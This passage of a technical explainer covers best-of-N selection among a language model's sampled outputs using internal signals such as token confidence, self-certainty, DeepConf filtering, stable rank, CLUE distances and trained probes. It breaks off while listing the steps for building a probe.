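# Choosing among a language model's sampled outputs with signals from inside the model

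## How a selector chooses among sampled outputs

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece, with some randomness in each choice. Ten runs of the same prompt therefore tend to produce ten different outputs, some better than others. Whoever runs the model can draw several outputs and show the user only one. The outputs drawn for one prompt are *candidates*, and N is their number. A *selector* is a procedure for scoring the candidates and choosing which one, if any, to return to the user.

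The scores can come from outside the model or from inside it. An *external judge* is a separate model, or a person, that reads each candidate's text and grades it. *White-box signals* are quantities computed from the internals of the model that wrote the candidates, such as the probability it assigned to each word. The model already produces these quantities while writing an answer, so using them takes very little extra computation.

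A good selector would help a lot, even with the strongest models. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) compares one attempt with five on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI agents. If a task counts as solved when any of the five attempts works, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gains 13.0 percentage points and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gains 20.9. A user who receives a single answer gets that gain only if the selector picks a successful attempt.

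### Where the candidates and the signals come from

A language model's input and output are sequences of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. A *forward pass* is one run of the network over the text so far. The pass turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which the network's layers revise one after another. A *hidden state*, also called an activation, is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so an answer of 100 tokens produces about 13 million numbers. One family of white-box signals uses these hidden states.

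The other family arises at the top of the network. There the model turns the last token's hidden state into a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting the operator chooses. The software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts another forward pass. If only three tokens were possible, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, the first token's probability would rise to about 87%. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 100%, so the outputs become identical and a selector has nothing to choose between.

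A single badly chosen token can make a whole answer false, because the model has to continue from it. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". Few true endings remain, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 finished the sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, which is false. Another sample that avoided the word "smallest" might have been true.

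The usual tool for reading hidden states is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from them. For example, a correctness probe might read the hidden state at the end of an answer and output 0.8, an estimated 80% chance that the answer is right. A *prompt-side probe* reads only the hidden states on the prompt's tokens. All N candidates share the same prompt and therefore these hidden states, so the probe gives every candidate the same score. It may be excellent at detecting hard questions or dangerous requests, but it can't help choose among the candidates. A *response-side probe* reads the hidden states on each candidate's own tokens, so its scores can differ between candidates.

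### Who can read the signals, and what a judge costs

The operator, meaning the company or person whose computers run the model, can record all of these numbers. A user of a text-only interface gets none of them. Some commercial services have exposed some of these numbers, the logits. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) name GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 as examples in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*. They also trained a version of their probe on logits alone, using three small open models as stand-ins for such services. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, this version chose correct answers 52.8% of the time on average, against 57.5% for the version with access to every layer.

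An external judge needs only the text, so anyone can use one. However, it has to process every candidate from the beginning, and getting M opinions on each of N candidates takes M × N calls. With 128 candidates and three opinions each, a single question takes 384 calls. Prompting the original model to grade its own answers has the same drawback, since the model must read them all again. Buvanesh and colleagues have the model grade several candidates in one call, and groups of four reduce the 384 calls to 96.

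A hidden-state reader avoids the second reading of each candidate that a judge model needs. It can also be much smaller. The judges in Guo and colleagues' comparison had 6.7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the probe had 180,000 to 300,000. Li and Zhu (2026) estimate in *HSRM* that their reader, with about 2 million parameters, needs roughly 100,000 times less arithmetic per candidate than a judge with 7 billion. However, a probe fits only the model it was trained for, and in Li and Zhu's tests the large judge still did better on the harder maths benchmarks.

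### One question, four candidates

Suppose a model is asked how much a pen costs if a notebook and the pen cost 1.10 dollars together and the notebook costs 1 dollar more than the pen. The right answer is 5 cents, though 10 cents is tempting. The model produces four candidates, and a selector scores them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Candidate | Final answer | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
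| A | 5 cents | yes | 0.80 |
| B | 10 cents | no | 0.70 |
| C | 10 cents | no | 0.40 |
| D | 55 cents | no | 0.20 |

A random pick is right one time in four. On average that is no better than sampling once, so it serves as the baseline.

*Majority vote* does not use the scores. It returns the most common final answer, here 10 cents, which is wrong. Voting does better than this on most benchmarks, and *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) suggests this is because there are many ways to get a question wrong and few ways to get it right, so the correct answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. In this puzzle, however, the model repeats the same wrong answer. More samples would not help, because the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, point out that the accuracy of voting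 therefore levels off at the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is correct. Voting also needs short answers that a program can match, which rules out essays and most conversation.

*Best-of-N* returns the candidate with the highest score. In the table that is A, so the user gets the right answer. The choice depends entirely on the scores, so if A and B had swapped scores, best-of-N would have returned the wrong answer, 10 cents, with no sign of the error.

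A *threshold filter* discards every candidate on the wrong side of a fixed cut-off. With the cut-off at 0.6, candidates A and B survive, and the system needs another rule to choose between them; choosing at random would be right half the time. At 0.75, only A survives. At 0.9, no candidate survives, and the system must either decline to answer or sample again. Azaria and Mitchell suggested sampling again when a statement is false. The system would delete the statement, lower the probability of its words so that the model does not repeat it, and generate a new one.

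Operators can combine these rules. A weighted vote, one of the methods surveyed in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), adds up the scores of the candidates that give each answer. In the table, the totals are 1.10 for 10 cents and 0.80 for 5 cents, so the wrong answer wins because its two mediocre scores add up to more than the right answer's one good score. Conditional majority voting, which appears in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (2025), is a combination that takes less compute. The system draws one sample and scores it with a probe, then draws more samples and takes a vote only if the score is low.

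### The ceiling, and how far selectors fall short of it

No selector can return a correct candidate that the model never produced. *Oracle accuracy* is the share of questions with at least one correct candidate among the N: if 87 questions out of 100 have one, oracle accuracy is 87%, and that is the ceiling for any selector choosing from those pools. Researchers also call it coverage or pass@N. To estimate it for a smaller number k of samples, they draw N, count the correct ones, c, and compute the chance that a random k of the N include at least one of them:

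$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

For the puzzle, with N = 4, c = 1 and k = 2, this gives one half. The final figure is the average over all questions. It slightly overstates the model's ability, because a candidate that reaches the right number through bad reasoning or luck still counts as correct.

Oracle accuracy keeps rising as N grows, but selectors mostly improve more slowly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. Oracle accuracy rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the largest improvement from any of their selectors, which used majority vote and reward models (external judges trained to score text), was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Later work with more typical numbers of samples finds smaller gaps. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) reports an average gap of 14.4 points between a single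 sample and the oracle over 32 samples, across six models and four benchmarks. Li and Zhu's hidden-state reader also fell short of the oracle, reaching 56.8% compared with 87.1%, with eight candidates per question from Llama-3.1-8B on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

The gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it closes when software can check the answer. Brown and colleagues used each project's own tests to pick among attempted fixes for real software bugs, and the share of bugs fixed rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. Bay and Yearick say that few domains allow such checks, among them code with a test suite, proofs with a proof checker and numerical answers with an answer key. They add that a wrong program can still pass a finite set of tests.

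Buvanesh and colleagues tested whether more judging improves selection, using two open models that graded their own answers, 128 per question. For a pair of candidates, one correct and one wrong, let p be the probability that the grading ranks the wrong one higher. This error is the sum of squared bias, p², and variance, p(1 − p). Variance is the inconsistency between rounds of grading, and averaging over more rounds reduces it. Squared bias stays large for pairs that the model ranks backwards every time. In the experiments, variance generally fell with more grading, while bias fell at first and then flattened out. The best method levelled off at an average of 14.3 points below oracle accuracy. More grading by the same model therefore makes its verdicts more consistent, but past some point hardly makes them more correct. This is a good reason to look for evidence other than the text, although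 the model's internals may not contain it.

### Measuring the scores themselves

The most common measure of a score is *AUROC*, the chance that a random positive example (say, a correct answer) scores above a random negative one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers usually compute AUROC on answers pooled from many questions, but a selector only compares answers to the same question. *Within-question AUROC* measures how well a score ranks answers to the same question.

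*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70 of every 100 answers scored 0.7 should be correct. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Halving every score leaves the AUROC and the best-of-N choice unchanged, but it destroys the calibration and makes any cut-off set on the original scores too high.

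A filter's *true positive rate* is the share of bad outputs it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of good outputs it flags. A filter that flags 30 of 40 bad outputs and 8 of 160 good ones has rates of 75% and 5%. Moving the cut-off so that the filter flags more outputs usually raises both rates.

Azaria and Mitchell's results illustrate the difference between ranking and calibration. They applied a truth classifier to 245 sentences that a model had written, about half of them true, and it labelled roughly 70% of them true. With the cut-off at 0.5, the version that read the model's last layer was right on 62% of the sentences. They then used 30% of the sentences to find a better cut-off, near 0.87, and accuracy on the rest was 71%. Changing the cut-off would not affect a best-of-N selector using the same scores, because it picks the output with the highest score.

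### Origins

Selection by a trained scorer became prominent with Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues' *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They sampled 100 solutions to each school maths problem, ranked them with a second language model trained to predict correctness, and returned the top one. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. The verifier was external to the model it graded and, by default, just as large.

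In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model its own answer and measured the probability it assigned to the label "True". This score can differ between candidates. They also trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. The prediction had an AUROC of 0.864 on unseen trivia questions, but it cannot be used to choose among candidates because it is the same for all of them.

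Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. They used statements on six topics and always tested on a topic left out of training. The classifier was right 71% of the time with one language model and 83% with another. It judged statements one at a time, and they did not test it for choosing among several outputs. Guo and colleagues and Li and Zhu have since tested this kind of choice, using a small model to rank outputs from their hidden states, whereas Cobbe's verifier ranked them from their text.

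## Scores that need no training: token probabilities and activation statistics

The simplest white-box signals use a fixed formula, with no probe, to turn numbers the model computed while writing each candidate into one score. Most of these formulas measure *confidence*, meaning how strongly the model favoured some tokens over others. They help a selector only if the model tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones to the same question.

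### Four measures of confidence

The plainest measure is the mean log-probability of the tokens in the candidate:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i(y_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $y_i$ is the token sampled at position $i$, and $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability the model gave it. Without dividing by $n$, the score would count against long candidates, because every extra token makes the sum more negative. Some papers use *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the negative of the mean log-probability. The candidate with the lowest perplexity is therefore the one with the highest mean log-probability.

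The other three measures take in tokens that the software could have drawn but didn't. *Entropy* measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the vocabulary at one position, so low entropy means high confidence:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j} p_i(j)\log p_i(j)$$

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a measure that compares the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution, in which all $V$ tokens of the vocabulary are equally likely:

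$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\cdot p_i(j)\big)$$

It is zero when the model has no preference at all, and it grows as the probability gathers on a few tokens.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, built a selection method called DeepConf on a similar quantity, which uses only the $k$ most likely tokens at each position:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_i(j)$$

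A high value means high confidence, despite the minus sign. When the most likely token has nearly all the probability, the next most likely tokens have tiny probabilities, so their negative logarithms are large.

The table gives an example of all four, using a vocabulary of four tokens and an answer of two tokens. The software draws the most likely token both times.

| Measure | Position 1 (97%, 1%, 1%, 1%) | Position 2 (70%, 10%, 10%, 10%) | Average |
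|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the drawn token | −0.03 | −0.36 | −0.19 |
| Entropy | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Self-certainty | 2.08 | 0.43 | 1.25 |
| Token confidence, k = 2 | 2.32 | 1.33 | 1.82 |

All four measures indicate that the model is more certain at position 1. If the software had drawn one of the 10% tokens at position 2, the average log-probability would have fallen to −1.17. The other three measures would have stayed the same, because they depend only on the model's distribution and not on which token is drawn from it.

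Self-certainty also gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight. At position 1, the three tokens with almost no probability contribute more than the total score, and the most likely token slightly reduces it. In a real vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 tokens, the score mostly reflects how little probability the model assigns to tokens it will never output. DeepConf's version, token confidence, leaves out most of these tokens. If $k$ were the size of the whole vocabulary, token confidence would equal self-certainty plus the constant $\log V$, and the two would rank candidates identically.

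### Windows, low points and endings

Candidates from reasoning models often run to thousands of tokens, most of them intermediate reasoning. Averaging confidence over the whole candidate can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down. Fu and colleagues therefore also average token confidence over a sliding window of, say, 2,048 tokens, and then summarise the windows in one of several ways. *Lowest-group confidence* is the value of the lowest-scoring window. *Bottom-10% confidence* is the mean of the lowest-scoring tenth of the windows. *Tail confidence* is the mean over the last 2,048 tokens, where the model reaches its answer.

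These summaries can rank candidates differently. Suppose one candidate has window values of 12, 11, 12, 7, 11 and 13, and another has 10 throughout. The first has a higher mean (11 against 10) and a higher final value (13 against 10), but the second has a higher worst window (10 against 7). Fu and colleagues argue for using the worst window because sharp drops, often around words such as "wait" and "however", tend to come before errors.

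The start of a candidate is a weak signal of whether its answer is correct. When Fu and colleagues kept only the candidates with the most confident first tenth, average accuracy fell from 83.0% to 81.9%. They attributed this to early tokens mostly setting up the problem and paraphrasing the question. Other researchers measured windows along the whole text and also found that later windows generally separated right from wrong answers better.

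### Self-certainty against the vote

Kang and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They drew 64 candidates per question at temperature 0.6 and compared selectors on the same candidates, leaving out any from which a program could not extract an answer. On a set of recent maths problems, best-of-N accuracy with self-certainty kept rising up to 32 and 64 candidates, while accuracy with every other measure levelled off or declined after 16.

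However, best-of-N with self-certainty did worse than simply counting answers. These are the results on the MATH benchmark with 64 candidates.

| Selection rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First candidate with a readable answer | 49.1% |
| Candidate with the highest self-certainty | 56.7% |
| Answer with the highest average self-certainty | 32.9% |
| Majority vote | 63.4% |
| Answer with the highest total self-certainty | 63.5% |
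| Borda vote, p = 1.2 | 64.1% |

Self-certainty is informative, since selecting by it beats taking the first candidate by more than seven points, but the vote is more informative. The third row shows how badly a confidence score can do when the selector ignores how many candidates gave each answer. An answer that appears once, in a candidate with an unusually high score, beats an answer that appears forty times with ordinary scores. This happens more often with more candidates, and the rule's accuracy fell from 46.9% with eight candidates to 32.9% with 64.

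Adding up the scores for each answer, as in the weighted vote described earlier, keeps the count. Its weakness is that the result depends on the scale of the scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave their order intact but turn the weighted vote into something very close to a plain one. Kang and colleagues avoid this by using only the ranking, in a method they adapted from the Borda count, an election rule. The candidate with rank $r$ out of $N$ casts this many votes for its answer:

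$$(N-r+1)^p$$

When $p = 0$, every candidate has one vote, so the rule is majority voting. As $p$ grows, the top candidate dominates and the rule approaches best-of-N. In the pen puzzle from the previous section, candidate A, which gives the correct answer of 5 cents, ranks first, and B and C, which both give 10 cents, rank second and third. With $p = 1$, 10 cents wins by 3 + 2 = 5 votes to 4. With $p = 2$, 5 cents wins by 16 votes to 9 + 4 = 13.

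The gain over a plain vote is small. Averaged over four benchmarks and two sample sizes, Borda voting with $p = 1.2$ was right 56.5% of the time and the plain vote 56.1%. The best value of $p$ also changes with the task and the number of candidates. On MATH with 64 candidates, $p = 2$ lowered accuracy to 60.0%, which is worse than the plain vote. Kang and colleagues recommend searching for $p$ by trial, which requires questions with known answers, so the method still needs some labelled data.

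Self-certainty is more useful for writing code, where voting fails because two correct programs rarely match character for character. Kang and colleagues tested two models on a code-writing benchmark. For both, choosing the program with the highest self-certainty beat *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token, and the advantage grew with N.

### Filtering the voters, and stopping weak candidates early

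DeepConf keeps only the most confident candidates, either the top 10% or the top 90%, and then takes a vote among them, weighted by confidence. Fu and colleagues tested it with five open reasoning models of 8 to 120 billion parameters on five hard benchmarks, four of them from maths competitions. For each problem they generated 4,096 candidates and drew 512 of them at random 64 times, applying each rule to every draw.

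Weighting without a filter barely helped. Across 23 pairs of model and benchmark, the plain vote averaged 83.0%, and each weighted vote averaged between 83.0% and 83.2%. One possible reason is that right and wrong candidates have similar weights. If right candidates have an average weight of 11 and wrong ones 10, the weights can overturn a wrong majority only when the wrong answer has less than 10% more votes than the right one.

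The filter had more effect, with the average rising to 84.5% when keeping the top 10% by tail confidence and to 84.4% with lowest-group confidence. DeepSeek-8B went from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT 2025, a university-run maths tournament, and GPT-OSS-120B went from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025, a US contest for strong school students. But each benchmark has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and the second gain amounts to about one problem. Repeating the draw 64 times reduces the effect of chance in sampling, but it doesn't show how the method would do on a different 30 problems.

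DeepConf can also save computing by stopping weak candidates before they finish. The procedure for each question runs as follows.

1. The model writes 16 complete candidates as a warm-up, and the software records the lowest-group confidence of each.
2. The software sets a cut-off that only the top 10% of the warm-up candidates would pass (or the top 90%, in a cautious version).
3. The model writes further candidates. If the confidence of the current window drops below the cut-off, the software abandons that candidate.
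4. Sampling ends when one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote, or when the budget of 512 runs out.

The stopping rule suits lowest-group confidence because a minimum can't rise as the text gets longer. Once a candidate falls below the cut-off, it stays below it, so the filter would have discarded it anyway.

With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this cut token use by 84.7%, from 323 million to 49 million, and accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. A good part of such savings comes from step 4. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, voting over 512 full candidates took about 200 million tokens. Abandoning weak candidates cut this to 140 million, and ending sampling once the votes agreed cut it further to 66 million. The agreement rule needs no confidence scores, so an operator could add it to an ordinary majority vote.

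### What later tests found

Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) report the most direct re-test in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, 128 candidates per question, and 300 test questions from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths), MATH, and science and maths subjects from MMLU (multiple choice).

| Rule | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
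|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Tail confidence, top 90% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| Bottom-10% confidence, top 90% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 81.3% |
| Tail confidence, top 10% | 92.3% | 93.7% | 74.7% |
| Bottom-10% confidence, top 10% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 73.3% |

Keeping 90% of the candidates changed the result by at most one of the 300 questions, or a third of a point, in either direction. Keeping 10% lowered accuracy every time, by as much as eight points on MMLU. Liu and colleagues suggest that the number of candidates explains the difference from Fu's results, because the top 10% of 128 is about 13 voters and the top 10% of 512 is about 51. That may be part of the explanation, but Liu's model was also smaller and the benchmarks easier, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Liu and colleagues also trained a small network that takes the whole sequence of confidence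 values as input, but even this improved on the vote by less than one point.

Other re-tests mostly find small gains. In *Adapter Thickets* (2026), filtering votes among 160 candidates by mean log-probability added about half a point for three of four differently trained sets of models. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), agents using the best version of DeepConf completed 43.8% of tasks on one benchmark of website tasks, against 43.2% with majority voting. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, tested a model with half a billion parameters and eight candidates per question. On GSM8K, plain voting at temperature 1 was right 31.6% of the time, self-certainty 32.2% and DeepConf 33.4%. Plain voting at temperature 0.6 reached 41.3%, so lowering the temperature helped far more than either score.

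At least one result is more favourable. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) proposes a rule based on how confidence changes over a candidate. On average, the rule beat majority voting by 5.4%, DeepConf weighting by 4.8% and DeepConf's top-10% tail filter by 1.7%. By these figures, weighting beat the vote by about 0.6% and the tail filter beat it by about 3.7%. Weighting alone thus consistently adds almost nothing, while the 10% filter helps considerably in some settings and hurts in others.

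A filter can raise the share of correct candidates without changing which answer wins the vote. *Believe Your Model* (2026) tests a two-stage, confidence-based filter on 128 candidates per question from an 8-billion-parameter model, and the share of correct candidates rose from 69.3% to 80.4%. But on questions where the correct answer already has most of the votes, removing wrong candidates only widens its lead. Accuracy improves only on questions where a wrong answer was ahead and the filter removes enough of its votes for the correct answer to win.

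### When the model is confidently wrong

On those same questions, confidence is often least reliable. A model that has learned a false fact or a faulty method may apply it the same way every time, with token probabilities as peaked as they would be for a correct answer. Suppose 300 of 512 candidates are right and 212 are wrong, but the wrong ones are more fluent and make up 30 of the 51 most confident. A plain vote over all 512 gives the right answer. Keeping only the most confident 10% leaves a wrong majority, and weighting those votes by confidence makes the result slightly worse.

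Fu and colleagues found that keeping the top 10% of outputs by lowest-group confidence raised accuracy in 12 of 20 settings, by up to 9.4 points, and lowered it in 8, by up to 4.7. They attribute the losses to cases where confidence concentrates on an incorrect answer. Filters using other measures sometimes lowered accuracy more. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the top-10% tail filter lowered it from 82.6% to 75.7%. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT 2025, a filter on mean confidence lowered it from 92.9% to 80.3%.

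Keeping 90% limits both the damage and the benefit, because the filter removes only a tenth of the votes. In the same 20 settings, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.7. The confidence scores don't indicate which questions the strict filter would help, so an operator can't use them to decide when to apply it.

Correlated errors make the problem worse, because when nearly all candidates make the same mistake, the confident ones make it too. In *Adapter Thickets*, filtering did not help the fourth set of candidates, whose errors were the most correlated. Accuracy rose in six settings, fell in six and stayed the same in four.

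A model's confidence can even be higher on wrong answers than on correct ones. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) tests Kadavath and colleagues' method of asking a model for the probability that its own answer is true. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model on hard multiple-choice questions, this probability had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The quarter of answers with the highest probabilities were correct 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all answers. This result is probably not typical, because the model was small and the temperature high, but it shows that an operator has to check whether higher scores go with correct answers before using them.

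### Semantic entropy

Token entropy has a known flaw as a measure of doubt about facts. A model may be undecided between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which is doubt about wording only. *Semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used to detect false statements in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, removes this effect. The system samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, usually with a second model that checks whether each answer implies the other. It then adds up the probability of each group and computes the entropy over groups:

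$$-\sum_{c} P(c)\log P(c)$$

In the pen puzzle, one candidate gives 5 cents, two give 10 cents and one gives 55 cents. If each candidate counts equally, the groups have probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the semantic entropy is 1.04. If all four had given 10 cents, the semantic entropy would be 0.

Semantic entropy is one number per question, computed from all the candidates together, so, like a prompt-side probe, it can't rank them. It can help decide whether to return any answer or draw more samples. To choose between candidates, a selector could use the probability of each candidate's group, meaning the set of candidates that share its meaning. Returning a member of the most probable group is a majority vote by meaning. If the model keeps repeating one false answer, this vote selects it, and semantic entropy doesn't reveal the error because it is near zero.

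### Confidence and length

A confidence score that correlates with answer length can look like a measure of correctness, because hard questions tend to produce both longer answers and more wrong ones. Length can also help predict correctness among answers to the same question. Fu and colleagues cite research in which preferring shorter chains of reasoning raised accuracy. A useful check is therefore to rank the candidates for each question by length alone and see whether the confidence score does better.

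Kang and colleagues plotted each of their measures against answer length for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Longer answers scored higher on every measure except self-certainty, which stayed roughly flat. They also found that outputs with no answer tended to score well on perplexity. In many of these, the model was repeating itself, which makes each next token easy to predict. Such outputs scored low on self-certainty. These results are good evidence that self-certainty isn't a proxy for length with that model and those maths problems.

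The direction of the length effect depends on the setting. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write code, using confidence as the reward instead of test results. They tried four confidence measures, including self-certainty. Within 100 training steps, average output shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while a model trained on real test results stayed at about 5,300. Self-certainty rose from 23.8 to above 30. Under the self-certainty reward, accuracy on the coding benchmark eventually fell to 9.3%, when training on test results had reached 15.4%. Training optimizes a score much harder than choosing among 64 candidates does, so a selector won't necessarily behave this way. But the experiment shows that short, poor outputs can score high on all four measures.

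DeepConf's lowest-group confidence is a minimum over windows, so a longer candidate has more chances to hit a low value. If two candidates have similar token confidence overall, the shorter one will usually score higher. Some of the measure's benefit may come from favoring short candidates. Tail confidence averages a fixed number of tokens, so it doesn't have this built-in bias, though the endings of long and short candidates may still differ.

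### Stable rank

The scores so far use only the top of the network. Other researchers have looked for signs of quality in the hidden states, again with fixed formulas. Tang and Yang (2025), in *SR-GRPO*, proposed *stable rank*, which measures how many directions a candidate's hidden states spread over. Stack the hidden states of a candidate's $T$ tokens into a matrix $H$ with one row per token. Then:

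$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\|H\|_F^2}{\|H\|_2^2}$$

The numerator, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the matrix. The denominator, the squared spectral norm, is the part of that total along the strongest direction. For example, if two tokens have hidden states (3, 0) and (0, 3), the total is 18 and the strongest direction accounts for 9, so the stable rank is 18/9 = 2. If both hidden states are (3, 0), the strongest direction accounts for all 18 and the stable rank is 1.

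The idea is that better answers use more directions. Tang and Yang tested it on RewardBench, a set of paired responses where one is known to be better, and the better response had the higher stable rank in 84% of pairs. Best-of-N selection with stable rank was 11.3 points more accurate on average than greedy decoding. But greedy decoding is a weak baseline. In Kang's experiments, majority voting, which uses no score, beat it by about ten points.

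In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) compared stable rank with majority voting. They drew up to 99 candidates per question from Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of factual questions and one of maths problems. Stable rank did clearly worse than majority voting on all three, and it sometimes got worse as the number of candidates grew. They explain that an elaborate wrong answer can spread over more directions than a brief correct one. With more candidates, an extreme outlier is more likely, and best-of-N picks that outlier. A vote weighted by the model's own estimate that each answer is true (confidence-informed self-consistency) did better in the same comparison.

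Stable rank may rise with length, both for this reason and because it can't exceed the number of tokens. A one-token answer always scores 1, and a ten-token answer scores at most 10. This limit matters little for long texts, but the activations of a text that covers more ground can still spread across more directions. Until someone compares candidates of equal length, a high stable rank may partly reflect a long, varied answer. On factual questions, though, correct answers tended to be short, and Marina and colleagues found that the length of the final answer was one of the most useful inputs to their ranking method.

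### Comparing a candidate with past successes and failures

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses hidden states in another way. The method needs candidates with known outcomes but trains no weights, and it applies to reasoning models that mark where their reasoning begins and ends. For each candidate, it subtracts the hidden states at the start marker from those at the end marker, at every layer. The difference, $\Delta h$, describes how the model's state changed during the reasoning. Subtracting the starting state is meant to remove the influence of the prompt.

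CLUE then averages $\Delta h$ over 10,000 correct candidates to get a success centre, and over 10,000 incorrect ones to get a failure centre. For a new candidate, it measures the straight-line distance from $\Delta h$ to each centre at every layer, averages the distances over layers, and labels the candidate correct if the success centre is closer. For example, suppose there is one layer and $\Delta h$ has two numbers. If the success centre is (4, 1) and the failure centre is (1, 3), a candidate at (3, 1) is 1 from the success centre and about 2.8 from the failure centre, so CLUE labels it correct. To choose among candidates, Liang and colleagues rank them by distance to the success centre alone.

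CLUE took its centres from older competition problems and was tested on AIME 2024 and 2025, with 64 candidates per problem. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, CLUE labelled 80.9% of candidates correctly, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4o judging the final write-up. For a stronger 4-billion-parameter model, CLUE scored 81.1% and GPT-4o 80.1%, but accepting every candidate would have scored about 78%. That baseline is implied by CLUE's own rates, since it accepted 89.5% of the stronger model's correct candidates and rejected only 51.3% of its wrong ones.

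Such figures also pool candidates from different problems, so the selection test is more relevant here. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, a majority vote over all 64 candidates was right on 56.7% of problems, and a vote over the 16 closest to the success centre was right on 70.0%. This gain of four problems out of 30 is promising, but chance could account for much of it.

Length is a plausible confounder for CLUE. The hidden state at the end marker comes after the whole reasoning, which may be 3,000 tokens in one candidate and 30,000 in another. If wrong candidates tend to be longer, the two centres will differ partly because of length, and distance to the success centre will partly measure length. Liang and colleagues ran experiments with output limits from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, but changing the limit doesn't separate the effect of length from that of correctness. Building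 the centres from right and wrong candidates of matching length would separate them.

*Silence the Judge* (2026) uses a related method that needs no labels, based on the last hidden state of each candidate answer to school maths problems. In a sample of 1,000 candidates, 913 correct ones lay close to the common centre, at an average distance of 0.25, and 34 incorrect ones lay scattered around it at an average of 1.03. Because most candidates were correct, the common centre was in effect the centre of the correct ones. If the model usually gave the same wrong answer to a question, the centre would lie among the wrong candidates, and closeness to it would favour that answer, as a majority vote would.

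## Probes trained to recognise correct answers

The distance that Liang and colleagues use in CLUE counts every number in a hidden state equally, although many of those numbers may have nothing to do with correctness. A trained probe learns from labelled examples which numbers matter. The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by its own weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

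$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, so the language model doesn't change.

### From samples to scores

Building and using such a probe takes six steps.

1. Sample several candidates for each of a few hundred or a few thousand questions with known answers.
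2. Label each candidate right or wrong.
3. Store the hidden states that the model computed while writing it.
4. Choose the layers and token positions the probe will read, and a way to *pool* many tokens, meaning to combine them into one score.
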